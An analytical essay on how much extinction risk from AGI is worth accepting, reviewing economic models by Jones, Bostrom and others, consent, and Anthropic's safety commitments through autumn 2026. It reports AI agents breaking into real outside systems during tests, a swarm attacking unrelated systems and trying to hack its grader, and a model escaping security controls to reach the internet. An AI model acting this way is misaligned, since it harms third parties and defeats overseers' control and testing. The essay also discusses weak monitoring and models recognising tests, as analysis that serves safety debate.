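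In his first model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss of life then cancels the gain in wealth. With γ at 1, they use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and face a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start at all, even with γ at 1, because the break-even value falls to five times a year's consumption and a year of life is already worth six times.

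His second model is closer to the decision to launch AGI, because the whole danger comes at the start. He discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year, half for impatience and half for the ordinary chance of dying. With γ at 2,

*U*₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

*U*₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7,

and the limit is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The first term is the value of living at the maximum wellbeing of 7 from now on. The second is what people lose by not being there yet, which shrinks faster when growth is faster. AI can only remove part of that second term, and ordinary growth would remove much of it anyway.

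### Longer lives

The limit rises a great deal if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, *U*₁ becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones's results for the second model are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
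|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra money soon stops adding much to a good life, but an extra year is worth about as much as the year before it. Someone who did not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of death to double their lifespan.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether longer life requires AGI. If ordinary medicine, or AI too weak to threaten anybody, would halve the death rate anyway, then *U*₀ rises too and the limit at γ = 2 falls back to about 4%. A company leader who justifies a 10% risk by the cures AGI will bring has to believe that people could not get most of those cures more safely.

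Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar formula for wellbeing but get far lower limits on acceptable risk than Jones when γ is above 1. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, their limit is about 45% when γ is 1 but only 0.28% when it is 1.5. At these higher values of γ, their limits are lower than Jones's mostly because they set a much lower level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. With γ at 2, people in Jones's model consume seven times that level today. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people consume about 47,000 times that level, so AI could add almost nothing to their wellbeing. Jones's assumption seems more realistic, because he fitted it to what people will pay to avoid small risks of death.

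### Paying to reduce the risk

Even a risk worth taking may be worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of national output every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened.

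Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the calculation ten million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures count only people now alive. Adding one future generation of the same size to the main example raises the best amount to 29.5%. A column in DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified.

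A leader who puts the risk at 10%, rather than Jones's 1%, should want this spending for his own sake. But his company would pay the whole cost of its safety work and receive only a small part of the benefit. Jones ends by noting the "huge externalities" of what AI laboratories do, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

Fear of extinction might also make people less willing to pay to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, start from the fact that people care less about benefits they may not live to enjoy. Parents still place some value on benefits that come after their own deaths, because their children will enjoy them, but extinction would kill the children too. For a family of constant size that believes the yearly risk of extinction is *M*, a benefit *t* years away is worth (1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same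 benefit now. If *M* is 2%, a benefit 20 years away loses a third of its value. People who came to believe in a higher risk would therefore invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe a particular measure will work, they also expect a longer future and value it more. This exception is large, since people who pay for safety research presumably think it might work. In Jones's spending model, where money reduces the danger, doubling the initial risk to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 23.2%. The paradox fits people who feel they cannot affect the danger, such as an employee who is sure a rival would build the same system anyway.

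### Bostrom's operation

Critics of AI companies often compare building AGI to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People who refuse to play Russian roulette survive, but everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and about 170,000 people die every day.

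Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Developing it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing them was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on valuing the last of them as much as the first. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Discounting future years also lowers the limit. With an annual death rate *m* and a discount rate ρ, the rest of a life is worth 1/(*m* + ρ). At a 3% discount rate, that is 18.2 without AI and 32.6 with it, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

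These limits compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before AI, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of disaster. Without discounting, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. They should wait nearly three years if the risk starts at 25%, and more than nine if it starts at 50%. If it starts at 10%, they should launch at once, because a year's delay would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while about 2.5% of them would die of something else. Discounting at 3% lowers the threshold to 15% and lengthens the wait to almost five years when the risk starts at 25%.

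Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. A company could pause alone only if it had a lead over its rivals to give up, and he thinks any lead today is a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban, and he does not claim that his models settle what governments should do.

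### Ordinary people and dangerous systems

Jones and Bostrom ask which gambles would be good for the people exposed to them, but someone may also take a gamble that is bad for most of those people. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that a person could do so without having unusual values.

One of its examples is a customer who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. He believes that such AI systems are gradually taking resources and power from humanity, and he objects to this. But his own purchase adds very little to the problem, and hiring the human would cost him $9,900 more. This explanation of the race concerns customers, while most others concern founders and investors.

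In the other example, a developer must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built. She thinks that models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but gives only a 1% chance that this model is large enough. Cancelling the project would badly damage her career. Suppose she values humanity's future at ten times her career. A 1% chance of losing that future is then as bad to her as losing a tenth of her career, so she goes ahead if cancelling would set her career back by more than a tenth. If there is also an 80% chance that another team would deploy an equally dangerous model, cancelling removes only a fifth of the risk, and she goes ahead if it would set her career back by more than a fiftieth.

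Giving up ten careers would be a very small sacrifice to save eight billion lives. AI Impacts replies that people commonly give strangers' interests much less weight than their own, and rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who need it more.

The argument is most convincing when each decision adds only a little danger, or when the disaster would come decades later. It explains less about a leader who expects superintelligence within a few years and puts the total risk at 10%. His own life is at stake too, so he would still need to expect a large benefit from success to accept that risk.

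### Rich and poor, old and young

The benefit is not equally large for everybody. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth, and so more reason to gamble for it. His formula gives these limits when γ is 2:

| Consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 10% | 33% |
| Average | 4.9% | 29% |
| Ten times the average | 0.5% | 25% |

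On these figures, wealth is a poor reason for a rich founder to risk his life, even if he stands to make billions. Jones (2025) wondered in a set of slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". With γ at 1, someone with ten times the average consumption would still accept about a 30% risk of death for growth alone. Founders may instead hope to live much longer, which would benefit a rich person nearly as much as anyone else. This seems the more natural explanation for someone who already has everything money can buy, though he would have to believe that AGI is the way to get a longer life.

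The table also assumes that the poor get their share of the growth. If the owners of AI kept most of it, poor people would run the same risk of death for a much smaller reward.

Age makes a larger difference in Bostrom's model. Suppose an older person has ten years left and a younger person has 60, and both discount the future at 3%. If the alternative is never building AGI, the older person should accept a risk of up to 76% and the younger person up to 34%. Their answers differ even more on how long to wait. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the older person should want to launch once the risk is down to 42%, while the younger person should wait until it falls to about 10%. From a starting risk of 25%, the younger person would wait eight years, by which time more than half of the people in the older person's position would be dead.

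Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch. He concedes that old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake. Older people may also doubt that an earlier launch would benefit them. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that AI could kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

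### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves them out. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that selfish people should accept more danger than humanity as a whole should, so this omission matters.

Jones shows that caring about future generations does not always make people more cautious. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give the future more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too.

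That result again compares using AI now with never using it. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, each year equally valuable. Waiting ten years for AGI loses at most the benefits of those ten years, which are 0.1% of the total, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who gives future people full weight should therefore accept a far longer wait than Bostrom's patients would, even if he wants AGI eventually.

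Some philosophers reply that nobody is wronged by never being born. Even on that view, people now alive have children who could expect to outlive them by decades. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that ordinary people care about their children and about the world not ending. A calculation of personal life expectancy leaves out both concerns.

### Consent

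A founder willing to accept a 10% risk of death from AGI would, by launching it, also impose that risk on some eight billion people who have not agreed to it. Many of them would accept only a smaller risk, but they could not refuse it as they could refuse an operation or a hazardous job.

Defenders of AGI can answer that people did not agree to the present situation either. If AGI would cure cancer, those who stop it leave cancer patients to die. Those deaths would be a serious loss, but surgeons may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would probably lengthen his life. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save him, and would want a stronger justification for killing than a gain in average life expectancy.

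Jones's results make it unlikely that people would agree on an acceptable risk even if they all understood the benefits. For growth alone, his limit falls from 35% to 1.9% as γ rises from about 1 to 3, and people who differ by that much could all be reasoning correctly. Some of them would gladly accept a 10% risk that others would find outrageous.

A better reply is that requiring everyone's consent would rule out cars and power stations, which also kill people who never agreed to them. Societies accept those risks because they are small, public authorities can limit them, and victims or their families can claim compensation. A 10% risk of extinction is large, and extinction would leave no one to compensate. A legislature could still approve the gamble on its citizens' behalf, which would be much better than leaving the decision to a company, but people in other countries would have no vote.

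In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but would accept only 2% is also unlikely to found an AI company, so founders who worry about the risk will mostly be people willing to accept a high one. These founders' willingness to risk their own lives is a poor guide to what anyone else would accept.

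## Anthropic's case for building, 2021 to summer 2026

Anthropic's founders argued that their company would make AGI less dangerous for everyone, so they could justify building it without an unusual appetite for risk. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Altman.

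Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within about ten years, because the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year and larger models were predictably more capable. Nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and Anthropic thought researchers could not solve this problem with small models. Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles and needs less feedback from people. Researchers also had to test whether their methods still worked as models grew, and they would need large models to show that such models were very dangerous, if that turned out to be true.

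Anthropic admitted that its approach forced "a difficult trade-off". Research done for safety reasons could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. The company tried to limit the harm by not publishing most of its work on making models more capable.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Matuschak objected that it left out incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist it. He also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

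### The race to the top

Amodei answers the last question with what he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to make other companies adopt them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

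This could plausibly work in hiring, since frontier companies have competed for the same researchers from the start. But Amodei is describing his own success and does not name the practices or the companies. The method also favours practices that candidates can see from outside, such as a published policy, over ones they cannot, such as how well a company monitors its models internally.

If the race to the top works, it changes the arithmetic of starting a new laboratory. Without it, entry makes the world safer only if *h*, the risk that hurrying adds to each laboratory, is smaller than *q*(*a* − *b*), where *q* is the newcomer's chance of being first, *a* the existing laboratory's risk and *b* the newcomer's. If the newcomer's example also lowers its rival's risk by *u*, entry helps when

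*h* < *q*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*u*.

In the calculation used for OpenAI's founding, the newcomer had an even chance of being first and raised the total risk by 2 points. It would now lower the total if its example made the rival safer by more than 4 points. Even a newcomer with no chance of being first (*q* = 0) lowers the total risk if *u* is larger than *h*.

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others up more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Leading therefore raises both *u* and *h*, and the strategy succeeds only if *u* rises enough. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, though he also says the company has made many mistakes.

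### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

The best-known Anthropic practice that other firms may have copied is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. For instance, a model able to help make biological weapons would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

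That order is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks of this kind, and Google DeepMind had published its own a few days earlier. Anthropic probably supplied the template, but it is much harder to tell whether its rivals used it to attract staff or to satisfy ministers.

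Since then, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have all called for frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for such rules. A company that publishes a plan because California requires one is not racing to the top, but Anthropic can still claim some credit if legislators drew on its policy. Influence through law may also last longer, because a rival cannot drop a legal duty when it becomes burdensome.

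The law can also give a company a lower standard to meet. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

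Filters that block questions about biological weapons are a better test than published plans, because they cost money to run and can annoy legitimate users. Anthropic says some companies have introduced filters similar to its own. But Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei also says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's filters as a selling point against it. Strict filters can therefore lose a company customers, even though they impress recruits.

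In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Within hours, Altman promised that "we will do the same" (quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). No law required either commitment, although Anthropic and OpenAI were both under public pressure after their models had broken into real systems that summer. Even CA23 (2026), who criticizes Anthropic at length in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

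Companies can copy each other's loopholes too. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic also made its promises depend on what its rivals did.

### An option to stop

Anthropic's plan always included the possibility of stopping. In 2023 it wrote that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, its role would be to collect evidence and "sound the alarm". If the problem looked nearly unsolvable, Anthropic might turn all its efforts to safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Amodei still believes safe AI is possible, and wrote in November 2026 that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

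An option like this is worth something only if the company can recognise the danger in time, can afford to stop, and would change the outcome by stopping. These chances multiply. Suppose that AI development as a whole has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. If Anthropic would recognise the danger half the time, would then stop half the time, and would prevent the disaster in one of every five cases in which it stopped, its option lowers the risk by

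20% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 percentage point.

If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry enough to add more than one point of risk, that harm outweighs the option's benefit. The option would be worth four points if Anthropic's decision to stop would persuade rivals or governments four times out of five.

The timing of the information also matters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares slowing down to study them to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". This is a coherent reason to keep the option of a pause open without using it yet. But it leaves a narrow window, after models become informative and before they become too dangerous to study, and a racing company will pass through it quickly.

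Anthropic first withheld a model in 2022, when it used the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for safety research instead of releasing it. It had trained the model that spring, some months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had little to lose by waiting because it had no existing product that could lose customers. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

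The delay kept Anthropic from starting the chatbot race, but it didn't stop OpenAI from doing so. If the false rumour about Anthropic's plans did hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, Anthropic's product sped up a rival even though Anthropic had chosen not to sell it.

### What changed about pausing alone

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. This promise did not depend on what anyone else did, which made it stronger than OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a sufficiently trustworthy rival.

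In October 2024 Anthropic loosened some of the testing rules, for example by allowing up to six months between full evaluations instead of three, but it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025 it switched on the stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, which proved affordable. At that level of protection, the policy seems to have worked as intended, since it gave staff a deadline for building better filters.

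Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised delays, but only for "highly capable" models and only in some circumstances. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

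| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
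| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is the case most models of the race are about. Anthropic no longer promised to stop in that case.

Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge and slower laboratory trials were out of date by the time they finished. Governments had done less than it hoped. One company might be unable to provide some of the protections that more dangerous models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. And if Anthropic paused while others went on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".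 An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about pace is weaker than it looks. In Gan's model, where the three laboratories are equally careful, a laboratory that nearly stops its capability research still makes a catastrophe less likely, even if the others continue. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the company that paused were much more careful than the ones that pulled ahead. Anthropic believes it is that much more careful, but nearly every company in the race believes the same about itself.

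The promise to match careful competitors is easier to defend. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stay slow because each expects the other to respond in kind, and an unconditional pause gives a rival no such reason to be careful. But Anthropic's promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive laboratory, in China or anywhere else, would be enough to release Anthropic from it.

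Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic responded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen and that it was being honest in advance. That is better than quietly ignoring the rule later. Still, a promise to stop is meant to bind a company when stopping becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected that to happen. It did so in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it first had models it would hold back from the public, though nothing published shows that one led to the other.

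### Mythos and Fable

Those models belonged to a class called Mythos. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, another Mythos-class model, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Amodei later wrote that by waiting from February to June "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

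This is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. The company could recognise the danger because hacking is fairly easy to test, and it could wait because it was ahead.

The delay also gave defenders about two months with the model before the public had anything like it. The advantage did not last long. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

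A sceptic could add that having a model too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled it to make them.

More important for the option to stop, Anthropic delayed a release but not the development of its next model. Withholding a model protects the world from customers who would misuse it. It does much less to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or helping to build a successor that nobody can control, because that danger begins inside the company. None of Anthropic's best-known acts of restraint, from the first Claude to Mythos, involved halting the training of a more capable model.

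### Would it recognise the danger?

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. Its later trouble detecting incidents gives some reason to worry about this. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a fourth, from January. The company found that one seven months later, in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

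Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered February to July and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent summary, adds that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier, and that its best tests of automated research had become too easy to distinguish one model from another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

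METR reviewed the report's case on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

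This review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or cut any part and did neither, which is to its credit given how critical the conclusions were. But METR thought the risk was low because the models' capabilities were limited, and Anthropic is working to make them more capable. As it does, it will have to rely on the safeguards and tests that METR found inadequate.

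METR came to a similar view of the danger that AI might speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic can't be sure whether a model has crossed the threshold, the threshold is not much use as a signal to stop.

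Outsiders can't easily settle such doubts. METR's evaluators had extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But this concern makes it harder to warn the world that AI is improving itself too fast, because the evidence most likely to convince people may also show rivals how to do it.

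### Could it afford to stop?

Stopping has become much more expensive since 2022. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and Calvin counts $500 billion in deals for computing power. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, so the first few weeks might cost little, but customers would leave as rivals released better models.

How long Anthropic could pause depends on its lead. Amodei spoke of several months in early 2026, but CA23 expects Anthropic to be able to pause for less than one month when it matters most. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a one-month pause lowers a 25% risk to about 24.8%. So short a pause would reduce the risk substantially only if research went much faster at the end, as Bostrom expects. Under the February policy, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead ends once it no longer believes its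 lead is significant.

### Did Anthropic bring forward what it feared?

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics now come from AI safety, the field that produced it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's own company is winning the race he warns about. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control and only then use its lead to work on safety.

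The critics can cite considerable evidence. Before they left OpenAI, members of Anthropic's founding team worked out how predictably models improve with size and led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. In 2023 Anthropic worried that using AI in AI research could make progress especially fast. By the autumn of 2026, according to Calvin's list, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and Anthropic was spending heavily on computing to speed up that research. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this was happening at Anthropic as well as elsewhere.

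Amodei replies, in a response Mowshowitz reprints, that much of this follows from the strategy he has always described. He argues that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that a company at the frontier has to buy computers. He accepts that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He also lists nine decisions that he says hurt Anthropic commercially, including the Mythos delay, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. These decisions show that Anthropic does not always put revenue first, but they don't settle how much it has sped up everyone else.

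He thinks the company could have handled some remarks better, including "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, that remark would justify any amount of hurry. Amodei does not seem to believe it, since he writes in a note to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If that is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

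Gan's model suggests how much influence Anthropic would need to offset the risk added by its entry. In the model, the arrival of a third laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To undo that increase, the newcomer would have to devote five times as much of its computing power to safety and persuade both rivals to do the same. The numbers are illustrative, but copying a rival's published policy or filters is a much smaller change than a fivefold increase in safety computing.

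Anthropic's defenders can answer that another company would have become the third laboratory. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Meta has since reached the frontier with its own money. If both would have done so without Anthropic, then Anthropic added less risk. In Gan's model, a fourth laboratory raises the risk by only 6 points, and a smaller improvement in everyone's precautions could offset it. This defence is stronger for 2026 than for 2022, when xAI did not exist and Meta had not reached the frontier.

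## Autumn 2026: calls to slow down and a sale of shares

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that this recursive self-improvement might outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

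The other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if its own agents had caused the incident.

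The first reason has better evidence than the botnet forecast, which rests on Amodei's judgement. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

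He proposed three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check a company's safety practices and training, and report incidents | Each company, alone if necessary |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with help from their governments |
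| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The United States, China and others |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators could make slowing down easier, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold each other to a slow pace without a contract if each would soon notice the other speeding up. Evaluators inside every frontier company could alert the other companies to a speedup if the companies let them publish that information.

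Within hours, Altman promised to match the commitment, and Karpf notes that he and Musk both responded favourably to the wider proposal. OpenAI went further that month and postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Cheng (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that it was rare for the major laboratories to agree on something so critical, but saw other forces still pushing them to accelerate. Google's position was less clear, as it signed a White House safety accord at the end of September, but in late November the head of Google DeepMind still described reaching AGI first as a long-term aim.

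Companies can agree to slow down but want different rules. A limit on how fast each company may improve keeps them in their present order, which suits the leader. A ceiling on capability that lasts until safety catches up lets the others reach the leader's level. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself at all, points out that Anthropic was ahead and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Musk's company was behind, as it had been when he signed the pause letter in 2023. Supporting a slowdown doesn't prove bad faith, but each company could expect to benefit from some version of the plan.

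### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release better models more slowly, customers would get less for their money in the meantime, which is the usual objection to cartels.

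Good intentions may not protect firms from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One reason for this strictness is that firms can also harm the public by coordinating the pace of a technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government suit that accused them of conspiring to hold back equipment for reducing pollution.

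The law still allows several ways to slow down. A company may slow down by itself and speed up again if its rivals do not follow. Competitors can often write technical safety standards together, especially if the standards do not limit output. The step that would slow the race most depends on the government. Congress could exempt agreements on pacing, or a regulator could limit how fast every company moves, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

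### The White House accord

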